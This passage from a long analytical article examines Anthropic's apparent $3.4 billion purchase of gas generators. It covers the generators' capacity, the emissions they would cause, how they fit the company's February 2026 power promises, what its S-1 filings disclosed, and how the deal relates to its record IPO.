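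Neither company has published the total capacity in gigawatts, but it can be estimated from the price. 22V Research put the going rate for Nvidia's newest chips at $16 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 2.3 gigawatts. Short-term computing costs more, so the actual capacity is probably lower. Even at twice that rate, the capacity would be almost 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than the generators are likely to support. Anthropic could therefore lose more capacity in 90 days than it gains from two years of generator deliveries.

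SpaceX might want to end the arrangement because it trains its own AI model, Grok, in the same data centers. But Bloomberg reported in October that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX would need another tenant, or a very profitable use of its own for the data centers, before giving up that revenue.

Anthropic may itself end the SpaceX rental. It told investors that it intends to replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centers open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX rental to go first. If the generators power one of those data centers, some of their 1.1 gigawatts could replace computing that Anthropic already has, and its total capacity would then grow by less than 1.1 gigawatts.

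Under the notice period, SpaceX could withdraw in the spring of 2027, but the last generators may not arrive until the autumn of 2028, and they still need a site. If it did, Anthropic would have to replace most of the lost computing with other rented computing for about a year and a half.

### Anthropic's other gas projects

Anthropic had gas projects before it bought the generators. The largest is the Texas campus, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, described a 2,900-acre Texas site with Anthropic as its main tenant and a $16 billion financing package in which Google backs the senior debt (the loans repaid first).

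This is almost certainly the Nexus Hubbard campus. The blogger Reece (2026) located an Anthropic data center with Google's financial backing in Hubbard, Texas, which matches the descriptions by both Dina and Holbrook and colleagues.

The deal with Enchanted Rock covers another 300 to 500 megawatts. Enchanted Rock builds half-megawatt generator sets around a 21.9-liter V12 engine, so Anthropic will need between 600 and 1,000 of them. These can't be the machines from OnePWR, which Caterpillar makes.

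The Texas campus is harder to separate from the OnePWR order. The two are close in size, and Nexus Hubbard uses piston engines, the type Anthropic probably bought. Anthropic's first plan, to buy electricity from OnePWR, would also make sense if OnePWR was supposed to build the campus's power plant. When OnePWR ran short of money, Anthropic could have taken over the engines to keep its own project on schedule.

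On the other hand, Holbrook and colleagues wrote about the campus and its engine orders on 10 September, a couple of weeks before Anthropic reportedly signed with OnePWR. The developer had also arranged its loans by August, and lenders to a $16 billion project would normally want to know where its power was coming from. Both facts suggest that the campus already had a supplier, but that supplier could have been OnePWR, and nobody has produced a document that settles the question.

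The campus's air permit application could show whether the OnePWR order is for that site, because an applicant normally has to list the make and model of each engine. If most are Caterpillar engines, that becomes much more likely, but if they come from another manufacturer, the order is probably for somewhere else.

Anthropic's total on-site gas capacity depends on where the new generators are going. Better Data Center Project counts about 2.5 gigawatts at the company's known sites, which already includes the new generators if they are going to the Texas campus. If they are going to a new site, the total rises to about 4.2 gigawatts. On-site gas would equal between 17 and 28 percent of the 15 gigawatts of contracts, before subtracting reserve machines.

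Even at the higher figure, Anthropic would rely on the grid for nearly three quarters of its capacity. It would have more control over its power supply than most competitors, but only at some sites, and mostly through developers who own the plants.

Building data centers in Texas may also become slower. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reported in August that the governor, Greg Abbott, had announced a pause in data center approvals. Generators let a data center avoid the utility's queue, but that is of little use if the state stops approving data centers.

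### What the power would emit

Better Data Center Project published a study of Anthropic's power use and emissions on 16 November, eight days after the news of the purchase. It estimates that Anthropic's data centers could emit between 17 million and 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. (The totals include other greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.)

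The researchers worked out which power plants would supply each data center they could identify. For data centers with their own power plants, they used the equipment on site. For those on the grid, they used the marginal generators, which are the plants that would produce more to meet the extra demand. These are usually gas or coal plants, because wind, solar and nuclear plants already produce as much as they can. By this method, 87 percent of Anthropic's power in 2028 would come from gas and 11 percent from coal.

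The range is wide because it is uncertain how much power the sites will use on average, which depends on cooling and on how hard the computers work. Given the study's emission rates, the low estimate implies an average draw of about 4 gigawatts, the middle one 7.6 and the high one about 9. The middle figure is nearly 80 percent of the full 9.6 gigawatts, which assumes that almost every site in the upper count will be open and busy in 2028. That is rather optimistic about construction.

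The study also leaves out contracts without a known site, so its estimate is too low if those data centers open by 2028. It doesn't count renewable energy on US grids in Anthropic's favor, because Anthropic hasn't paid for any new wind or solar farms there. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to estimate what Anthropic's growth adds to emissions, but other companies report their emissions differently.

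This weakens the study's most striking comparison, that Anthropic could emit more than Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. Those three reported about 33 million tonnes for their electricity, slightly more than the study's middle estimate for Anthropic. Their figures use the average emissions of each local grid, including its wind, solar and nuclear plants. If Anthropic's grid power had the US average emission rate, the middle estimate would fall to around 25 million tonnes. Local grid averages would give a somewhat higher figure, because Anthropic's data centers tend to be on dirtier grids. Anthropic also rents computers from Google and Microsoft, so some of the same electricity may appear in their totals.

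At 80 percent of capacity, the new generators would emit roughly 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a sixth of the middle estimate. The 5.4 million tonnes doesn't include methane that leaks from pipelines or passes through the engines unburned.

The engines would emit about 990 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The study's average for all Anthropic's power is 1,033 to 1,076 pounds, because some of its sites rely on coal plants. By this measure, running its own engines is no worse for the climate than drawing power from the kind of grid where Anthropic usually builds. The engines would emit much more than the average US grid, at 767 pounds, or a modern combined-cycle gas plant, which reuses its waste heat to make more electricity. About 80 percent of the on-site capacity in the study consists of engines and turbines that don't reuse their heat this way.

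### The February promises

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. It also promised to pay for grid upgrades, by paying higher monthly electricity charges, and to invest in systems that cut its power use at times of peak demand. Anthropic said it would work to bring enough new generation online to match its data centers' needs. Until that generation is running, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover that amount.

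Anthropic also promised to be a responsible neighbor and address environmental impacts. Its promise on consumer prices also appears in the S-1, according to Global Data Center Hub.

The generators help meet the promise of new generation because they add capacity, and an off-grid site takes no electricity from other users. OnePWR had already ordered the machines, so another buyer might have used them if Anthropic hadn't, but they would still be new capacity.

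The generators can supply 1.1 gigawatts of computing, a small fraction of the data center needs that Anthropic has promised to match. Better Data Center Project found no direct commitment by Anthropic to new renewable power in the United States, only in Norway and Canada. Anthropic may be counting on new gas plants that utilities are building, or it may end up compensating consumers for years. It set no deadline for the new generation, so it is hard to say when it would have broken the promise.

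Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades costs it nothing at an off-grid site, because the site requires none. This is consistent with the promise's purpose, which was to keep upgrade costs off other customers' bills. If Anthropic later connects the site to the grid, it will have to pay for the upgrades then.

On-site gas fits Anthropic's promises least well on consumer prices. An off-grid plant competes with households for gas, which many use for heating and utilities burn to make power, though not for electricity. Anthropic promised to cover higher electricity prices but not higher gas bills, so it could meet every commitment and still leave some consumers paying more.

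This one purchase would have a small effect on gas prices, because the generators' average gas use would be around a quarter of one percent of US production. The effect could be much larger in an area where the local pipeline is crowded. For the whole industry, Day and Chediak cite 126 gigawatts of planned on-site gas plants at data centers. Running at 60 percent of capacity, and as efficiently as Anthropic's engines, those plants would burn about 15 billion cubic feet a day, around a seventh of US production. Developers won't build all of them, but even half would be enough to affect prices, and no single company's promise covers its share of that effect.

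The environmental commitment is too vague to test easily. The only measure Anthropic named was cooling that uses little water. Piston engines with radiators fit that well because they release their heat into the air and need very little water. Neighbors are more likely to object to the engines' exhaust and noise than to their water use.

These promises may not directly cover most of Anthropic's growth. They apply directly only where Anthropic works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, Anthropic wrote that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The computers it rents from SpaceX in Memphis seem to fall under that weaker wording, even though they depend partly on the turbines in the NAACP's lawsuit. A new building that a cloud company constructs mainly for Anthropic could fall under either wording.

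Anthropic's full promises could therefore cover more of its computing if the generators power sites that it develops with partners and if it gives up rented capacity in return. Anthropic would also have the most say over the type of power plant at dedicated data centers, and so far it has mostly chosen gas.

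## What the purchase meant for Anthropic's case to investors

The generators probably had little to do with the share sale. Anthropic had practical reasons to buy them when it did, it doesn't seem to have promoted them to investors, and $3.4 billion is small compared with its other commitments. The purchase still looks reasonable for shareholders if Anthropic has a site for the generators, because running short of computers costs it more than owning idle generators.

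### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Anthropic promises to work on new power generation for its data centers |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its S-1 |
| Late September | Anthropic agrees to take over OnePWR's generator orders |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 2 November | Anthropic files a first amendment, with third-quarter results |
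| 8 November | The Financial Times names Anthropic as the buyer |
| 10 November | Anthropic files a second amendment, and Fortune publishes its article |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the share price at $83 |
| 19 November | The shares begin trading |

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft filing, which lets the SEC review a company's figures before investors see them. It said this gave it "the option to go public", so it was preparing for a possible share sale almost four months before it agreed to buy the generators.

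The SEC's copy of Anthropic's S-1 is dated 26 October, not September, as Hong wrote in Fortune. Anthropic therefore had about a month after the September generator deal to include it in the filing. If Anthropic had filed in September, it might have done so before the deal, and nobody could expect the filing to mention it.

Anthropic's need for more computers is a simpler explanation for the generator purchase than a wish to impress investors. The purchase came "ahead of" the share sale, but so did everything else Anthropic signed that summer and autumn, and nobody suggests that it signed all of those contracts to impress investors. Global Data Center Hub reports that new or amended agreements after 30 June added about $245 billion to Anthropic's minimum obligations. The generators' price equals about 1.4 percent of that.

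OnePWR's troubles also explain the timing of the purchase. OnePWR needed money to complete its orders, so Anthropic would have risked losing the place in Caterpillar's queue if it had waited until after the share sale. Anthropic also made its promise on new power generation, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 11 February, before it submitted its first draft to the SEC.

Anthropic didn't need the proceeds of its stock sale to pay for the generators. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI blogger's close reading of the filing, put the company's funds at $131 billion, so the purchase would use about 2.6 percent of them.

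The share sale could still have influenced the purchase. A company about to disclose its weaknesses has a reason to fix them first, and Anthropic knew it would have to write about its power supply. A board paper or investor presentation that promoted the generators would be good evidence of this motive, but the dates alone are not.

Anthropic's public silence about the deal is also weaker evidence than it seems. US securities law limits how a company may promote itself outside the official prospectus around the time of a share sale. Anthropic published its June announcement under a rule that allows only a few basic facts. A press release in October about a record generator purchase could have caused legal trouble, so Anthropic might have stayed quiet even if it was proud of the deal.

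The same restriction doesn't explain why Anthropic would leave the deal out of the prospectus, where a company is supposed to make its case to investors.

### What the filings told investors

No version of the filing is known to disclose the OnePWR deal. EconoTimes found no mention of OnePWR in the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic could have confirmed the deal in the second amendment, which came two days after the Financial Times report. Hong took the commitments figure from that amendment but relied on the Financial Times and Piper Sandler for the deal, which suggests that Anthropic had not added it. The final prospectus is the version that counts legally, and a mention there would mean Anthropic had disclosed the deal to investors.

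A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. If Anthropic left the deal out, its lawyers probably decided that $3.4 billion was too small to matter by itself. In its own S-1, SpaceX disclosed turbine agreements worth less than Anthropic's purchase. The turbines supported SpaceX's case to investors for owning its infrastructure, whereas Anthropic was mostly describing a business that rents it.

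In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic described power mainly as a limit on its growth. It told investors that demand for electricity had grown faster than power plants and transmission networks, and that data center developers compete for electricity and suitable sites, EconoTimes reported. It also presented on-site generation as a source of risk, warning about gas prices and pipelines. In these passages, Anthropic did not say that it had spent billions of dollars on generators to address the problem.

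The more positive case was about Anthropic Direct, which Forlini reports Anthropic expects to make up a growing share of its investment in computing and to bring "long-term economic advantages". The first data center of this kind opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and rent under the five-year chip leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest. A dedicated site needs power, so the generators fit the strategy Anthropic presented to investors, even if it never mentioned the generators.

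Anthropic's total for commitments may include the generators without identifying them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first version to give that total. It covers purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic also reviewed later events up to 2 November. The total should therefore include any money Anthropic still owed on a generator deal from late September. Money it had already paid by the end of September would appear instead as spending on property and equipment.

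### Why the totals for commitments differ

News reports published in the three weeks after the S-1 gave very different figures for Anthropic's committed spending.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of computing for 2028 to 2031 |
| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | An approximate total based on the first S-1 |
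| $895.4 billion | First amendment, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Second amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

The first S-1 left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own. Global Data Center Hub lists about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, both at the end of June, plus the $245 billion that came later. These add up to $832 billion, but the sum is only a rough guide because the categories overlap. Forlini's total includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

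Forlini also dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025. That can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub's figures show only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases then. Anthropic probably listed the $417 billion as contracts signed later.

The two official totals differ by $5.5 billion, which is more than the price of the generators. Anthropic is unlikely to have added the generators in response to the Financial Times story, although the story appeared between the two amendments, because the company had already reviewed events up to 2 November, more than a month after the deal. The total also changes for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion in the first S-1 to $121.3 billion a week later, an increase of twice the price of the generators.

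Anthropic has to pay the $900.9 billion over many years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and about half of the total is due before 31 December 2030. (Hong wrote "before 2030", which is a year too early.) Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

### A small commitment but a large capital purchase

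The $3.4 billion looks either trivial or very large, depending on the comparison.

| Compared with | Amount | The generators' price as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Committed spending, second amendment | $900.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Funds on hand | $131 billion | 2.6% |
| Commitments due in the next 12 months | $70.7 billion | 4.8% |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | 20% |
| Property and equipment, first half of 2026 | $482 million | about 700% |

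Committed spending is the fairer comparison for judging the deal's possible effect on Anthropic's finances. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3.4 billion of revenue in about 18 days.

The comparison with property and equipment shows how unusual the purchase is for Anthropic. The company normally leaves such costs to cloud companies, landlords and leasing companies, and its promise to pay them helps them borrow.

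Investors had some warning of this change. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic expects a growing share of its computing investment to be capital spending and other commitments, such as leases. One $3.4 billion purchase doesn't make Anthropic an infrastructure owner, but a few more like it would start to affect how investors value the business, because owned equipment uses cash early and loses value over many years, whereas rent is spread over the period when the computers are earning money.

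The effect on reported profit would be modest. Writing off the generators evenly over 20 years would add $170 million a year to Anthropic's costs, before fuel and maintenance. That is less than half a percent of what the company was spending on computing by the third quarter.

### Why an investor might welcome the generators

Anthropic's third-quarter results are the best argument for the deal because they show how much a shortage of long-term capacity costs. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion in spending on short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

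Anthropic plans to replace this short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, but it hasn't published the price difference. If short-term computing costs 25 percent more, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $4.0 billion, saving Anthropic $1.0 billion in the quarter.

The generators could power roughly enough computing to make that replacement. 22V Research puts the going rate at $16 million per megawatt a year. With the same 25 percent added, $5.0 billion a quarter rents about 1 gigawatt, and the generators can probably power 1.1 gigawatts. The saving would then be $4.0 billion a year, a little more than the generators cost.

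The saving in that estimate requires a building and chips as well as the generators. It also depends on whether a lack of power is what delays the new site, and Anthropic won't see the full benefit until all the machines are running, which could be late 2028. Still, the generators would be worth buying even if they accounted for only a small part of the saving. If they brought forward the switch to cheaper computing by six months, Anthropic would save $2.0 billion and still have the machines.

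The deal may also reduce the risk that a supplier fails to deliver. In the first amendment, Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if they couldn't get it. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments by the end of September 2027. Most of the uncertain capacity is therefore due later, when many of the generators may also arrive.

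OnePWR is a small example of the risk, and Anthropic dealt with it by taking over the order. A company with $131 billion can do this for several suppliers, which may reassure investors when lenders are nervous. Elon Musk wrote on X on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk has an interest in making those companies look weak, because his company SpaceX competes with them to rent computers to Anthropic. However, Anthropic's own warning is consistent with his claim.

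Generators help only when a supplier lacks power. They wouldn't help one that can't borrow money for chips or loses the lease on its building. Most of the $213.8 billion may be at risk for reasons like these, in which case the deal removes only a small part of that risk.

### Why an investor might object

A skeptical investor would first point to Anthropic's slowing growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the weaker results on the day of the first amendment. Revenue rose by 47 percent in three months, which is exceptionally fast for a company of this size, but the increase of $5.4 billion was smaller than the previous quarter's $6.8 billion.

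Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference to what Anthropic can afford. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if growth continues at the third quarter's rate, and $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing. The $70.7 billion of commitments due in the same 12 months would use 37 percent of the higher figure and 87 percent of the lower one.

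Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will have, chief executive Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Even so, some of its contracts may require payment for capacity it doesn't use.

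The generators add to these fixed costs, and Anthropic may also have to buy gas at market prices. But for investors, the chips pose a much greater risk of overcommitment. Leaving the generators idle for a year would cost Anthropic about $340 million plus storage, assuming its money could have earned 10 percent elsewhere. At 22V Research's rate, renting 1.1 gigawatts of computing costs about $17.6 billion a year, most of it for the chips. Anthropic Direct is designed to put off the larger decision about chips, so having power ready before them is fairly cheap insurance.

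Anthropic can also sell generators it doesn't need, which is harder to do with a 20-year power contract. If it sold them all at half the purchase price, it would lose $1.7 billion. But Anthropic would be most likely to sell if demand for AI fell, and other companies would then be selling their generators too. The resale market is strong in 2026 because so many companies want on-site power at once, so investors can't count on similar prices in a slump.

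Another objection is that Anthropic has little experience owning power equipment, and that managers who deal with engines, permits and pipelines have less time for AI. Investors can't quantify this, but the cost seems more likely to come from mistakes and delays than from the purchase price.

On balance, the purchase helps shareholders if the generators have a site with gas and permits by the time they arrive. Otherwise, it is a mistake, but one Anthropic can easily afford.

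### The share price

Anthropic went public at a bad time for technology stocks. Fortune reported on 5 November that they were suffering their biggest sell-off since the Covid pandemic, as investors began to expect an early end to the data center boom. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) also mentioned a leadership shake-up at the chipmaker Nvidia and growing public opposition to data centers. Investors worried about the boom ending could easily have seen $3.4 billion of generators as another expensive bet on it.

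The share sale went better than expected. The $1.3 trillion valuation estimate in Fortune's article on the generators corresponds to a share price in the lower half of the $70 to $78 range. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of those, and Anthropic the rest.

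At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Oreskovic reported that the company would raise about $79.4 billion, or up to $92 billion if the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The sale was the largest ever by money raised, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, although SpaceX was valued higher, at $1.77 trillion.

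The price has swung widely since trading began:

- On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the sale price, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.
- They reached $115.10 that day but had fallen to $96 by 12:17 p.m. in New York, as recorded on Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*.
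- On 4 December they closed at $91.88 after rising 10.98 percent in a day, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reported. That implies a close of about $82.79 on 3 December, just below the sale price.
- Early on 7 December they fell by more than 2 percent in overnight trading.

Any effect of the generators would be almost impossible to find in these price movements. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the purchase cost about 19 cents a share. Even if investors thought the generators were worth five times what Anthropic paid, the net gain would be only about 75 cents a share. The share price rose about $9 on 4 December alone.

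Anthropic also had no public share price when the Financial Times published its story, so the nearest measure of investors' reaction was prediction markets, where people bet on the company's value. Mowshowitz estimated from them that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent on the news of its third-quarter revenue. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, that is $52 billion, or about 15 times the price of the generators. Investors evidently cared a lot about growth, and a single equipment purchase would hardly have affected the valuation.

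### What analysts and investors said about power

Some analysts treated power as important to Anthropic's value. On 3 November, five days before the news of the generators, Global Data Center Hub wrote that power was the tightest constraint in the filing, ahead of chips and capital. It was concerned about credit, because whoever finances a gas plant on one of Anthropic's 20-year contracts is betting on the company's ability to keep paying.

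No analyst or investor appears to have publicly cited the generators as a reason to buy the shares. This is not conclusive, because banks and brokers send much of their research only to clients. But Oreskovic's report on the pricing doesn't mention the deal, even though Fortune had published an article about it the week before. The report instead cites strong demand from business customers and Anthropic's need for money to invest in computing.

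*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the broker Needham began covering the shares on the first day of trading, with a buy rating and a target price of $150. That target would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion. Reaching it would require years of rapid growth and far more power than the generators can supply, so an analyst could consider power very important and still give little weight to this order.

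Individual investors may have been more aware of the deal than professionals were, because they are more likely to have read Fortune's headline than a prospectus of more than 300 pages. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors. Some may have bought shares partly because they thought Anthropic had "secured power autonomy". Nobody has surveyed them, and demand was so high that their views on generators are unlikely to have changed the price.

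Anthropic now has to publish regular financial reports, and its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. It should show how much the company spent on property and equipment in the second half of 2026. An increase of several billion dollars would suggest that Anthropic has already paid for most of the generators, while a small increase would mean that it has yet to pay most of the bill or that another company has taken over the order.
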